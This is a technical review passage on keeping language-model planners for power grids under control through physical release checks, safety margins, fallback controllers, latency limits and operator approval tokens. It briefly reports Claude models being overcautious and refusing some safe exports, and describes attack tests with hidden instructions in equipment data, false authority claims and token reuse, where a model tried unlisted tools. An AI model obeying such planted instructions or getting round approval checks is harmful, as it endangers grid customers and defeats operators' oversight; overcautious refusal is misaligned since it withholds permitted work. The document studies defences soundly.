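The rule is short enough to write as a formula, as Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, does. Let x be the estimated state of the network, a the proposed command, f̂(x, a) the state that the code predicts and S the safe set. Then

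G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) is in S, and G(x, a) = 0 otherwise.

The code releases a command only when G = 1. A state is in Rafy's safe set if the network is connected, the power-flow equations have a solution, every line and generator is within its limits, and any cuts to customers' load stay within a total limit and a stricter limit for critical loads.

The rule guarantees that no command takes the network out of the safe set, on three assumptions:

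1. Every command to the equipment goes through the check.
2. The equipment executes only commands that the check has released.
3. The prediction is exact for every quantity that the safe set limits.

To prove this, suppose the equipment executes a command a. By the first two assumptions, the check released a, so G(x, a) = 1. By the definition of G, the predicted state f̂(x, a) is in S. By the third assumption, the real state after the command matches the prediction in every quantity that S limits, so the real state is also in S.

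The proof assumes nothing about where the command came from, so it holds even if the planner picks commands at random. This is the design's main attraction. Engineers can also control whether the first two assumptions hold. In Rafy's design, the language model has no credentials for the equipment, so it can't send a command directly. A maintenance laptop with its own connection to the switches would break the guarantee, but the utility can find and disconnect it.

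The third assumption is never exactly true. Without it, the first two imply only that the predicted state is in the safe set. The rule already ensures this, and we can infer little from it about the real feeder. The guarantee also covers only the limits written into S.

### Simplex, enforceable policies and shields

Control engineers were using untrusted controllers under supervision long before language models existed. They developed the Simplex architecture to test complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. They used it to supervise neural networks that controlled a pendulum and a small rover.

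A Simplex monitor has to switch controllers while the safe controller can still recover the system. A pendulum that has tilted too far will fall whichever controller takes over, so the monitor must act at a smaller angle. Similarly, if the feeder's conventional automation needs ten minutes to reduce the load and a transformer can tolerate an overload for only five, the monitor has to act before the overload starts.

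Unlike Simplex, the physical check evaluates individual commands. Rafy traces this approach to computer security, particularly Schneider's 2000 work on enforceable policies, in which a monitor suppresses any event that would violate a policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. A policy declaration with fixed lists of options resembles the first arrangement, and a physical check is closer to the second.

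Unlike Rafy's rule, the shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues also takes later steps into account. They give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. On the feeder, suppose a battery holds 600 kWh and the planner proposes discharging 300 kWh at noon, when prices are high. The predicted state at noon is within every limit, so a one-step check releases the command. At hour 17 there is an excess of 544 kW for an hour, and the battery has only 300 kWh left to cover it.

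To prevent this, the shield treats the future as a game against the environment and allows an action only if the system can stay safe whatever the environment does next. That requires a model that includes everything the real environment might do. For the feeder, the model would have to include sudden clouds, failed breakers and customers who ignore a request. A shield that assumed the worst case for all of these might forbid most useful actions.

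Such a shield enforces only properties which require that something bad never happens, so it would satisfy its specification even if it refused every command. It can stop a command that would black out a branch, but it can't make anyone restore power to a branch that has already lost it.

### TwinGridShield on a 14-node network

Rafy tested the release rule on a standard 14-node network with five generators and 20 lines. The commands could change a generator's output, open a line, cut load or do nothing. The check used the DC approximation described in section 3, so it would have missed the low voltage on the feeder at hour 17.

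The commands came from a random source, not a language model. Rafy programmed it to choose an unsafe command with a probability of 84% in half of the 1,000 trials and 6% in the other half. In the 500 trials at 84%, 421 commands were unsafe. All 421 passed a format check, but the physical check blocked all of them and released every safe command.

Across both halves, the physical check rejected 461 commands. Of these, 330 would have overloaded a line, 66 would have cut off part of the network and 65 would have cut too much load. Half of the rejected commands were correctly written orders to open a line.

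The zero was expected because the same DC model, with the same network state and line ratings, determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the check refused. Any disagreement would have been a bug. Rafy says the result shows that the program follows its own rule and does not establish safety under model error. The source also drew its unsafe commands from the eight most severe available, so there were few borderline cases. The 84% figure is a setting and doesn't measure how often a language model would propose something dangerous.

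### When the real network differs from the model

Rafy's more informative experiment deliberately broke the third assumption. The check kept its original data, while the "real" network had either different loads or lower line ratings. The table shows the share of truly unsafe commands that the check accepted.

| Size of the error | Each load differs randomly by up to this much | Every true line rating is lower by this much |
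|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors matter less because they go in both directions. When one node draws more than the check assumes and another draws less, the errors partly cancel on the lines that supply both. The rating errors all overstate capacity, so the check approves some flows that are actually overloads. A uniform 20% error is a harsh but not absurd assumption, because a heatwave lowers the safe capacity of every overhead line in a district at once.

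The check refused no safe command at any level of error. When the true ratings were lower than the modelled ones, it couldn't have, because any command that exceeded a modelled rating also exceeded the true one. The results exclude trials in which the network was already outside its limits before the command. At the largest rating error, this removed 159 of the 1,000 trials.

### What a safety margin costs

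The usual remedy is to set the check's limit some margin below the recorded rating. Suppose the database rates a line at 100 MW, its true rating is 80 MW, and a command would raise the flow to 90 MW. Without a margin, the check releases the command because 90 MW is below 100 MW, and the line then carries 112.5% of its true rating. With a 20% margin, the limit is 80 MW and the check blocks the command.

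If the database was right, however, the same margin blocks every command that would put between 80 and 100 MW on the line, even though all of them are safe. In general, a margin m lowers the threshold to (1 − m) times the modelled rating. If the modelled rating is too high by a fraction δ of its value, the margin gives full protection only if m is at least δ. If m is larger than δ, the check also blocks some safe commands.

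The right margin therefore depends partly on the consequences of refusing a command. A large margin does little harm if it delays some solar exports by an hour, but it can do harm if it stops operators from restoring power to a hospital. Engineers could also set a separate margin for each line, with a small one where they have recently inspected the equipment and a large one where the records are old.

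In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured how often the check rejects safe requests on a simulated 123-node feeder with 26 solar installations. Each request asked to let some of the installations export more power, which raises the voltage. The upper voltage limit was 1.05 pu. With correct records and no margin, the check rejected 3% of safe requests. A margin of 0.5% raised that to 51%, and a margin of 1% raised it to 100%.

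These figures are so high mainly because Xia deliberately placed the requests near the limit. The safe ones were spread evenly between 1.04 and 1.0495 pu, so a threshold of about 1.045 pu excluded roughly half of them. A margin would reject far fewer safe requests on a feeder whose voltages stay further below the limit. But a utility most needs a check when a request is near the limit, so the experiment is a good reason to count rejected safe requests as a drawback of using a margin.

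### Wrong records and independent readings

Xia also introduced into the records the ordinary mistakes that accumulate at any utility. The check used only the faulty records, and a separate simulation of the true network determined whether each request was safe. In every column of the table, the code also runs a statistical test for mutually inconsistent measurements.

| Mistake in the records | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary check | With a 0.5% margin | With meter readings and a trial step |
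|---|---|---|---|
| Solar installation listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 13% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 0% | 10% |
| Inverter's voltage control switched off | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator one step off | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Capacitor bank listed as off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Section connected to a different supply | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe requests rejected when the records are correct | 3% | 51% | 22% |

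The two largest mistakes caused no unsafe approvals because the statistical test detected them. The drawback was that when a section of the feeder was connected differently from what the records showed, the ordinary check rejected every safe request, and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the records.

Smaller mistakes in the records were more dangerous. A feeder has three live wires, called phases, and a small solar installation usually connects to one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the power-flow calculation predicts a voltage rise on that wire and misses the rise on the wire the installation actually uses. The measurements show no obvious error, and the check approved 42% of the unsafe requests.

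Xia's remedy replaces the code's estimate of the present voltage with a reading from the customer's smart meter, which the ordinary check doesn't use. Suppose the estimated voltage at a house is 1.030 pu and the power flow predicts a rise of 0.015. The sum is 1.045, and the ordinary check passes the request. If the meter at the house reads 1.038, the sum is 1.053, and the code rejects the request. The code repeats this calculation at the four points where it predicts the largest rise.

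The code can't detect a mistake in the predicted voltage rise from meter readings alone, so it also carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial step and compares the actual voltage change with the prediction. For wrong phases, the meter readings alone reduced unsafe approvals from 42% to 28%, and adding the trial step reduced them to 12%. Many of the remaining failures followed the quarter-size step, because the discrepancy was too small to distinguish from meter noise. Because the trial step is a real action on the network, it also carries some risk, and in 0.1% of the runs with wrong phases the step itself pushed the voltage over the limit.

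For accidental mistakes, the plain margin stopped at least as many unsafe requests as the meters did, except on wrong phases, where it was one point lower. The meters blocked far fewer safe requests. In Xia's adversarial tests with falsified measurements, the independent readings prevented many more unsafe approvals than a margin did.

### Errors in the forecast

Checking a plan for later in the day requires a forecast as well as records. De Curtò and de Zarzà tested the effect of forecast error in experiment E3 of the feeder benchmark described in the previous section, adding noise to the load forecast at six levels from 0 to 0.40. As section 1 reported, the search executor lost the most, about 1,380 points per unit of noise, and the hierarchical executor lost the least. The predefined and sequential executors lost 821 and 926 points per unit of noise, respectively.

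Search may still be the best choice. It scored 294 points more than the predefined executor in the baseline runs, but it loses 559 points more than the executor for each unit of noise. At that rate it would fall behind at a noise level of about 0.5, which is beyond the range of the experiment. This estimate is rough because the baseline used five random days and E3 used only three of them.

E3 also shows one way a bad forecast can mislead a physical check. De Curtò and de Zarzà measured the share of requests that asked a customer for no more than 105% of the load the customer could actually cut. The reported slopes imply that at a noise level of 0.20, this share falls by about 14 percentage points for search and 8 for the predefined and sequential executors. If a household is using 1 kW and the plan calls for it to cut 2 kW, a power flow based on the same forecast will include a reduction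 that can't happen. The check could run the plan against several forecasts, including a pessimistic one, and release it only if it passes under all of them. This would add another margin and block some good plans.

The experiment changed only the forecast, so it gives no information about the kind of error that did the most damage in Rafy's test.

### Rougher predictions

Some checks use a simpler prediction than a full power flow, often to save time. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) built such a check for a neural network that adjusts 48 generators every tenth of a second on a simulated 140-node grid. The network has the same basic architecture as a language model, but he trained it on simulated control records instead of text.

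The check has two stages. The first estimates the new line flows by multiplying each generator's change by a sensitivity calculated for the present state of the grid. The second simulates the grid's frequency one second ahead, as if all the generators were a single machine. If either stage predicts a violation, a conventional controller takes over for that step.

Shamseldein recommends a margin of 10.24 MW, which is easier to justify than a round number because he measured the first shortcut's error. In 200 random changes of output, the largest error was usually below 7 MW. On lines rated at 600 to 1,400 MW, the margin is less than 2% of the rating. It covers only the shortcut's error, so a wrong rating in the database would need its own allowance.

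The check rejected about 1% of proposals under the network's training conditions. When the grid's original inertia was restored, which slowed changes in its frequency, the check rejected 99.9% and the conventional controller took over almost every time. A low rejection rate may therefore show only that the test resembled the training data.

The second stage models only one machine, so it can't show groups of generators swinging against each other, an oscillation that can grow until lines trip. In a simplified stability analysis, conventional control more than doubled the damping of the main oscillation, while the neural network added none. Shamseldein argues that this analysis can't represent a nonlinear controller properly, but he accepts that his check can't certify the damping either. The simulation also forces supply to match demand at every step, which keeps the frequency near normal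 under either controller. This makes the simulation a weak test of whether the second stage would prevent a frequency problem.

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses even less physics in its design for a water tank. When a forecasting program predicts that the tank will pass its critical level, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain it. The code subtracts the water each plan would drain from the forecast and selects the plan with the lowest predicted peak. Draining 30 mm per time step for ten steps lowers the rest of the forecast by 300 mm, regardless of how much the outlet pipe can carry or how full the next tank is.

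Every drain within the permitted range therefore looks helpful. The code can reject a proposal to add water, but so could a test for a minus sign. The code cannot recognise a harmful drain. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out hydraulic effects and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

They report that the design prevented a breach of the critical level in 5 of 15 trials, compared with 4 and 2 for versions with other forecasting programs. But the forecasts didn't predict a breach in every trial. The design prevented 5 of 8 predicted breaches, and the other versions prevented 4 of 4 and 2 of 6. They also used the adjusted forecast to judge success. As in Rafy's first experiment, the same model was used for the check and the scoring, and the result was not confirmed against any water level from outside the forecast.

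*From Detection to Action* (2026) uses language-model agents to respond to faults in process plants and tests each action in a detailed simulation first. Even this detailed simulation can validate an action only against faults that engineers have modelled in advance, so the check is least reliable for unfamiliar faults, when an operator would most want help.

### Language models that check for themselves

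Xia's study is the only one of these grid experiments in which language models proposed the commands. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) handled export requests. They had tools for running the power flow, reading meters and taking a trial step, but were not required to use them. When a solar installation was listed on the wrong phase, a simple script that trusted the estimate caused a violation in 13 of 23 unsafe requests, compared with 4 for Haiku, 1 for Sonnet and none for Opus.

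The models did better than the script mainly because they usually read the meters without being told to. They were also overcautious, and carried out only 68% to 76% of the safe exports. The script combined with Xia's full check carried out 96% of them. When Xia applied the full check to the models' decisions, the five violations fell to one. With 23 cases per model, these differences are suggestive at best, but they support keeping both a careful planner and a separate check.

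In a second experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the full check as a tool and compared optional with compulsory use. When the check was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. With wrong phases in the records, Haiku caused 9 violations and Sonnet 10 in 50 unsafe requests when the check was optional, and 11 and 13 when it was compulsory, a difference well within chance. Almost all of these violations came from commands that the check had approved, so a better check would have helped more than stricter enforcement.

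A script that never called the check caused 18 violations in 50 when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory. But the compulsory check also blocked all of the script's safe exports, because no command could go out without approval and the script never requested it.

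## Deadlines, outages and fallback control

If the language model hasn't finished its plan by the time customers need notice of a reduction, the hour-17 overload will occur unless another controller acts. A physical check can't prevent this because it can only reject plans it has received. The designer has to decide how long the code waits for the model, what takes over after that, and how long the feeder could run without the model.

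### How long to wait

The model can use only the time left over from the other steps. Suppose the feeder needs a corrective command within 30 seconds of a measurement. The executor and the physical check take 6 seconds, so the model's answer must arrive within 24 seconds to be useful. But the fallback controller, the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over when the model fails, needs 10 seconds. The code must therefore stop waiting for the model after 20 seconds, or the fallback will act too late.

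An average response time is little help in judging whether a model will meet that limit. In experiment M5 of the feeder benchmark, de Curtò and de Zarzà timed 60 policy declarations from each of five models. Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 2.46 seconds but a 95th percentile of 23.68 seconds, meaning that one answer in twenty took longer than that. GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 also had 95th percentiles above 4 seconds, while Gemma's and DeepSeek's were below. All the requests went through one shared service, so the times include queueing and can't be used to rank the models by speed. With 60 calls per model, the 95th percentile depends on about three of the slowest calls, so repeating the experiment could give a very different figure.

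Other hosted services have varied even more. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent identical questions to hosted models every hour for five days. Llama 3.1 405B took between 6.50 and 449.89 seconds to respond. The standard deviation of response time was under 4% of the mean for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but for Llama 3.1 70B it was 135% when requests came from Wisconsin and 43% when they came from South Carolina. OpenAI's paid priority service cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds and reduced the spread. Newer models have replaced all of these, but requests still queue at busy servers. A utility should therefore time the service it intends to use from its own site over several weeks.

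A longer answer also delays the executor, which can't start until the declaration is complete. *SimpleTool* (2026) points out that showing text as the model writes it makes a chat feel faster, but an incomplete tool call is useless. At 30 milliseconds per token, a 100-token declaration takes 3 seconds to write, and a 50-token explanation adds another 1.5. If the deadline is tight, the designer can ask for the explanation in a separate call after the executor has started.

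### Twenty-four calls a day

Suppose each hourly call is on time with probability 0.95 and the calls are independent. The chance that all 24 calls in a day are on time is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29, and on average 1.2 calls a day are late. For 95% of days to have no late calls, each call would have to be on time with probability 0.95^(1/24), or about 0.998. By the 3/n rule from section 2, demonstrating that rate would take about 1,400 calls with none late, which is nearly two months of hourly planning.

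*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for computers in cars, measures response time at the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks but at the 90th for its language model, whose task is not safety-critical. Under the 90th-percentile standard, a feeder planner called hourly could miss its deadline an average of 2.4 times a day and still pass.

The calls are probably not independent, since Bian and colleagues found that response times fluctuated differently from one day to the next. In an extreme case, a service might miss every deadline on one day in twenty and none on the other days. Its on-time rate would still be 95%, and far more days would be free of late calls than if calls were independent. But on the bad day the planner would be unavailable for all 24 hours, so the fallback would have to run much longer than it would for one late call.

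Clustered delays also make sending every request twice less effective. If delays were independent, both copies would be late only once in 400 calls, but two copies in the same queue may well be late together. The second copy could go to another provider, but a different model might return a different policy.

### A rule that enforces the deadline

Both the model and the executor need time to run. In experiment E4, de Curtò and de Zarzà gave each executor an assumed planning time and tested deadlines of 2, 4, 8 and 30 seconds for each planning step. As in the five-day comparison, the language model's bounded advice led the code to choose the hierarchical executor. A deterministic rule then replaced that executor if it would miss the deadline.

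With a deadline of either 2 or 4 seconds, nine planning steps a day were late without the rule and none were late with it. At 2 seconds, the rule switched to the sequential executor, which spent 13.33 seconds on planning over the day but never more than 2 seconds at a time, and the mean cost J was 1,485. At 4 seconds, the rule chose a search with two candidates, which needed 2.75 seconds in total, and J was 1,258. J was 2,388 for the hierarchical executor in the five-day comparison, so meeting the deadline also seems to have improved the physical result.

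That improvement was largely luck, because the rule tested only speed and the executor that was too slow happened to be the worst of the four. At deadlines of 8 and 30 seconds, the hierarchical executor was fast enough, so the rule left it in place, and the extra time probably led to a worse outcome.

The planning times were assumptions and excluded the language model's response time. If the advice took as long as a full declaration did in M5, more than half of Llama's answers would miss the 2-second deadline before the executor started. A median response of 2.46 seconds plus 2.75 seconds of search would take 5.21 seconds, which would also miss the 4-second deadline. E4 is good evidence that the rule works as designed, but it doesn't show that this planner could meet either deadline.

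### A learned selector and a fixed rule

Experiment E7 tested whether a program could learn which executor to use. De Curtò and de Zarzà ran all four executors in 144 scenarios, which combined four levels of feeder stress, three levels of forecast noise, two deadlines, two levels of customer resistance and three random seeds. Among the executors that met the deadline, search was best in 59 scenarios, predefined in 44 and sequential in 43, including two ties. Hierarchical was never best.

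The selector planned in advance used linear regression to predict each executor's J plus a 10,000-point penalty for missing the deadline. Its mean regret was 90.7, about the same as always using the sequential executor, and it never chose search. The size of the penalty is a likely reason, because a 4% error in predicting it amounts to 400 points, more than the 272 points that separated search from sequential in the five-day comparison.

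The researchers then removed any executor that couldn't meet the deadline before using the regression to compare the rest, and mean regret fell to 29.0. A rule with no learning did just as well, with a regret of 28.7. It used search if the assumed planning time of 5.5 seconds fitted the deadline, and the sequential executor otherwise. In the 72 scenarios where every executor was fast enough, the learned selector did 18.5 points worse than always using search.

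The researchers added the filter and the simple rule after the planned analysis, and the scenarios reuse only three seeds, so the gap between 29.0 and 28.7 is not meaningful. But an engineer can read and test a rule with one threshold in a few minutes, and the more complex regression showed no clear advantage. Fixed code should first exclude any option that would be late, and any learned component should choose only among the rest. No language model made the selection in E7, but the same standard should apply to one. De Curtò and de Zarzà estimate that even an ideal selector with the same information would have a regret of about 18, so a language model would have little room to improve.

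On a real system, the rule would also need a measured planning time instead of the assumed 5.5 seconds. A high percentile of the measured times would be a safer threshold than the average.

### When the fallback takes over

Losing the model does the least harm when no urgent task is waiting for it. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (Zakerian, 2026) describes a scheduler for computing tasks that autonomous vehicles send to nearby servers. Deterministic code places every task, while language-model agents adjust the code's settings once per group of 40 tasks. If no reply arrives, the code keeps the last accepted settings or returns to the defaults. A model call takes seconds, which is far too slow for placing individual tasks, but a late reply delays none of them. The agents brought no benefit under steady load and a gain of only 0.005 during a surge of critical tasks.

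Keeping the last settings is riskier on the feeder. A light policy that the model declared at 15:00, while the sun was still strong, could be badly wrong by 17:00. Each declaration should therefore have an expiry time, after which the executor stops using it.

In its December 2025 guidance, CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety standard. It also advises them to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways the system can fail and the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. The guidance leaves the details to each sector. The table shows one possible way to fill them in for the feeder.

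| Trigger | How it comes to light | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| One late answer | A timer outside the planner runs out | The last accepted policy, until it expires |
| No connection, or several late answers in a row | The timer's log | Coded search with standard settings |
| Repeated rejection by the physical check | The planner reaches its cap on attempts | Coded search, and an operator receives the reasons |
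| Old or inconsistent measurements | Timestamps and statistical tests | Local controllers and an operator |
| Poor results over several weeks | J or the rejection rate crosses a threshold | Coded search while engineers investigate |
| An operator's decision | A switch that works without the planner | Whatever the operator selects |

Coded search can't take over from the model when the measurements are bad, because it needs the same measurements. The designer has to check every fallback for dependencies it shares with the model.

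On the benchmark feeder, fixed search did better than Llama's complete declarations, so losing the declarations in an outage would have helped. In the form proposed in section 4, the model declares only which customers to leave out. An outage would then matter little, because the existing exclusions would stay in force and a clerk could enter new ones.

### Handing control over and back

When a fallback controller takes over, it needs a record of what the planner has already done. If the planner has asked thirty customers to cut back until 18:00, a fallback without that record may ask them again, or treat their lower demand as normal and plan for too little load at 18:00. The record should hold outstanding requests, switch positions, battery charge and every command that the equipment hasn't yet confirmed. It must be stored outside the planner so that the fallback can still read it if the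 planner fails.

If the model fails after the third of six steps in a switching sequence, the feeder may be left in a layout that was meant to be temporary. The executor should have the whole verified sequence and a safe way back from each step before it starts, so that it never has to wait for the model partway through.

A late answer can also arrive after the fallback has taken over. A reply delayed by 449 seconds, the slowest that Bian and colleagues recorded, would describe the feeder as it was seven and a half minutes earlier. Numbering the requests solves this by letting the executor discard any answer that doesn't match the current number.

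Control shouldn't return to the model after a single on-time reply, because it may then switch back and forth while the service is unreliable. The code can send test requests every minute and wait for several on-time replies in a row. If the service still answers only half its calls on time, three in a row will happen by chance one time in eight, but ten in a row only about once in 1,000. The stricter test can also delay the return to a healthy service, since one that is on time 95% of the time passes at the first attempt only 60% of the time. This delay does little harm because the fallback is running the feeder. Once the service passes, an operator can choose a calm hour for the return.

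Fallback control can become unreliable if nobody uses it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The fallback's settings also become outdated as customers move and add solar panels. A utility could run the feeder without the model for one day each month, including some hot afternoons, and compare the results with days when the model is running. This would show whether the fallback works, and might also show whether the model is useful enough to keep.

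### Weeks or months of isolation

A remote model may be unreachable for much longer than a few hours. On 5 May 2026, CISA released CI Fortify, guidance that asks operators to prepare for a conflict in which attackers already have some access to their control networks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, operators should assume that telecommunications, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable. They should be able to isolate vital equipment and run it safely "for weeks to months", and they should practise switching to manual operation in case isolation fails. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, lists cloud-hosted tools among the services that may be unavailable. The guidance is not binding, but CISA has started pilot assessments of how well operators can work in isolation.

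CISA modelled its advice on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025), which recommends that operators separate the systems vital to a service from the rest. A language model reached over the internet should never be in the vital group, because the utility would then have to keep open a connection it may need to cut.

The agencies followed this with a joint guide to isolation in July 2026, in which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) gives a five-step plan for a fictional electricity company. The company first blocks remote access to its control network, and at the third step it cuts all connections between that network and its other systems. It would lose a hosted planner at that step, before full isolation. The guide recommends setting the trigger for each step in advance, which would give the company time to save the current exclusions, start coded search and confirm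 that the fallback is running before it cuts the connection.

The guide also advises operators to test the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one at a time can miss dependencies. Coded search on the utility's own server might still depend on the internet for weather forecasts, the corporate network for user logins and an outside time service for its clock. In a commentary in the trade magazine POWER, JP Castellanos of the security firm Binary Defense points to CISA's warning about licensing servers, which operators may need to restore a system. For example, a solver may not start if it can't confirm its licence.

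The benchmark feeder had eight hours of violations a day without control, so sixty similar days of isolation would mean 480 such hours, too many for a fallback that relies on an engineer to work out each one by hand. Demand response might also stop working, because requests to customers travel over public telecommunications. The utility would then have to use its own switches to disconnect branches in rotation. It would need an offline copy of the list of protected households, since it may lose access to the customer database. Water utilities face much the same task, and WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* encourages them to map their connections, remove dependencies and test isolation regularly.

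### When the provider changes the model

A provider can also permanently replace or withdraw a model, while a utility may expect its control equipment to last for decades. The replacement may accept the same form but behave differently, as the five models in the feeder benchmark did. Engineers should treat any new version, including an upgrade, as a new planner.

The contract can require a fixed model version and notice of its withdrawal, and the log should record which version made each declaration. CISA advises owners to set operating bounds that reveal model changes affecting safety or performance. Before switching versions, engineers can replay saved feeder states and compare the declarations from both. In sixty calls, the number per model in the benchmark, a fault that affects one declaration in twenty has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affects one in a hundred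 has only a 45% chance. The new version also needs timing tests, since a better planner may be slower.

If the old version becomes unavailable before the new one passes, the fallback has to run the feeder in the meantime. A utility without a good fallback would be under pressure to approve the new model too quickly. In the EU, changing the model might also count as a significant design change and bring an older system under the AI Act's high-risk duties, described in section 2.

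### Running a model on site

A utility can avoid much of this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. The model then changes only when the utility changes it, and it can keep working without an outside connection if everything it relies on is also local. CISA advises asking vendors whether their AI products can run on site or without constant internet access, since some equipment with built-in AI needs a connection to function.

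Speed need not be an obstacle. According to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a model with 30 to 70 billion parameters on one high-end graphics processor typically answers in 200 milliseconds to several seconds when it handles one request at a time. Local hosting doesn't eliminate occasional slow responses, however. In tests reported in *Blink* (2026), the slowest responses from conventional serving software became much slower when other programs competed for the server's main processor. A dedicated machine would help, and the July isolation guide also requires separate hardware if the utility counts the planner as a vital system.

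The main obstacle to running the model on the utility's own hardware is cost. Bian and colleagues name the expense and technical difficulty of running large models as a major reason why most users rent them. CISA adds the cost of securing the extra hardware and software, and an isolated server may also miss security updates. The feeder planner's 24 daily calls of 3 seconds each would use the machine for only 72 seconds a day, less than 0.1% of the time, and the utility would need a second machine in case the first failed. A hosted service spreads the cost over many customers, but their requests queue because they share the same machines.

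Llama 3.3 70B is about as large as a model in that range gets, and coded search did better than its declarations on the benchmark feeder, so buying two servers to keep such a planner running through a crisis would be hard to justify. A local model would probably be more useful for reading letters and contracts, but that work can usually wait until the connection returns. A utility could therefore rent a remote model and have a clerk do the reading during outages.

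## Operator approval and use in control rooms

Several safeguards on the feeder depend on an operator, who approves switching plans, takes over a case when plans repeatedly fail the physical check, and decides when the planner may resume control after an outage. These approvals protect the network only if the operator has enough information and time to say no.

### What the operator needs to see

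When an operator is asked to approve the planner's reductions for hour 17, the screen should show the exact command, with the customers, the kilowatts requested from each, and the start and end times. A message that says only "Approve demand reduction on branch 3?" gives the operator almost nothing to judge. Code should produce the list from the same data that the executor will use. If the language model wrote the description, the operator could approve a sensible sentence while the executor did something different.

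The operator also needs to know the command's predicted effect, and a single prediction can mislead. In the example from section 4, the executor would have to request about 1,020 kW because customers deliver only about 53% of what is requested. If every customer complied in full, the import would fall from 1.644 MW to about 0.62 MW. At 53% it would fall to about 1.10 MW, which is at the cap, and at 40% only to 1.24 MW. A screen that showed only the full-compliance figure would make a marginal plan look safe. The operator should also see what would happen without the command and under the coded fallback plan, because a refusal is easier to justify when the alternative is known.

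Each number should come with its source and the age of its data, so that the operator can tell whether a voltage is a measurement, a forecast or the output of a power flow. An operator who notices that the load forecast predates a change in the weather has a good reason to ask for a new one.

It would also help if the approval screen listed what the code has not checked. The code has already compared the voltages from the power flow with their limits, so an operator who reads them again adds little. But the operator may know that a crew is still on branch 3 or that a customer phoned about a medical device, and the screen should prompt for that kind of knowledge.

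Reading all this takes time, which some deadlines don't allow. In the 30-second example from section 6, the fallback had to start after 20 seconds. If the model answers in 3 seconds and the executor and the physical check take 6, the operator has 11 seconds to read the command, judge it and respond. A decision that urgent should go to code, since the approval would be a formality. A plan for hour 17 that is ready by 15:00 leaves the operator plenty of time. However long the operator has, the software must treat no response as a refusal.

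The designer also has to decide how often the system asks the operator for approval. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes that an agent show the engineer its whole plan first, and ask again only when the study enters a new round of actions. This works well for simulations. For a switching sequence on a live feeder, one approval could cover all six steps if the screen lists them and the executor stops as soon as a step has an unexpected result.

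Each approval must apply to one command only. The software can issue a token, a short piece of data that unlocks the command once. If the model then adds a customer or changes 20 kW to 200 kW, the token no longer matches and the operator has to approve the new version.

### An assistant for the Greek transmission grid

Mylonas and colleagues built most of these ideas into the control-room assistant described in section 1. Its language model can choose among nine tools, three of which need approval: one that simulates line outages and two that start forecasts. None of the nine operates real equipment, so the experiment tests the approval mechanism but not its use for switching.

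When the model proposes one of the three, the software suspends the request and shows the operator a prompt. The token is valid for one user, one session, one tool and one set of inputs, and by default it expires after five minutes. The operator has to confirm in the interface itself. Typing "approved" in the chat has no effect, so an attacker can't approve a request that way.

A token for live switching would need one more condition, because a line can trip during the five minutes and the approved command may then have a different effect. The executor should repeat the physical check just before release and cancel the approval if the predicted result has changed by more than a small amount.

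Code outside the model, which Mylonas and colleagues call the governance layer, enforces four rules:

1. Only tools on the approved list can run.
2. No request can use more than a fixed number of steps, five by default.
3. No tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval.
4. Every number in the answer comes from a tool's output or from the inputs of the request.

Under the fourth rule, the code gives each result a label such as F1 and stores it with its unit, time and source. The model writes the label in its answer, and the code replaces it with the value. If the model types a number itself, the code withholds the whole answer and shows a plain summary of the results. This happened in 4 of 331 answers. Rojas and colleagues' solver-grounded rule checks figures after the model has written them. The fourth rule is stricter because it rejects even a correct number if the model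 typed it.

The benchmark has 118 tasks. Most are routine requests for measurements, network data or power flows, and others involve missing data, failed services or invalid requests. Fourteen are attacks. In one, an equipment description contains hidden instructions to the model. In others, the user claims to have the authority to skip approval or tries to reuse an old token.

Mylonas and colleagues ran every task five times with their main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, and then three times with each of four small open models (12 to 35 billion parameters), for 1,416 runs in the second experiment. The assistant never broke a rule in either experiment. In the first, the main model tried to use tools outside the list 15 times when under attack, and the code blocked every attempt. A more capable model might try cleverer ways around the rules, but it would have to get past the same code. The next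 section discusses how much a clean record proves statistically.

### What the layer adds, and what the model adds

The researchers also tested two altered versions of the system. In one, they removed the governance layer and let the model use the tools directly. In the other, they kept the layer but replaced the model with fixed rules that choose a tool based on words in the request. They ran each version through the 118 tasks three times. The routine tasks in the table are the 62 that require an answer from the tools.

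| Result | Model and layer | Model without layer | Layer with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without the required approval | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Answers with every number supported | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
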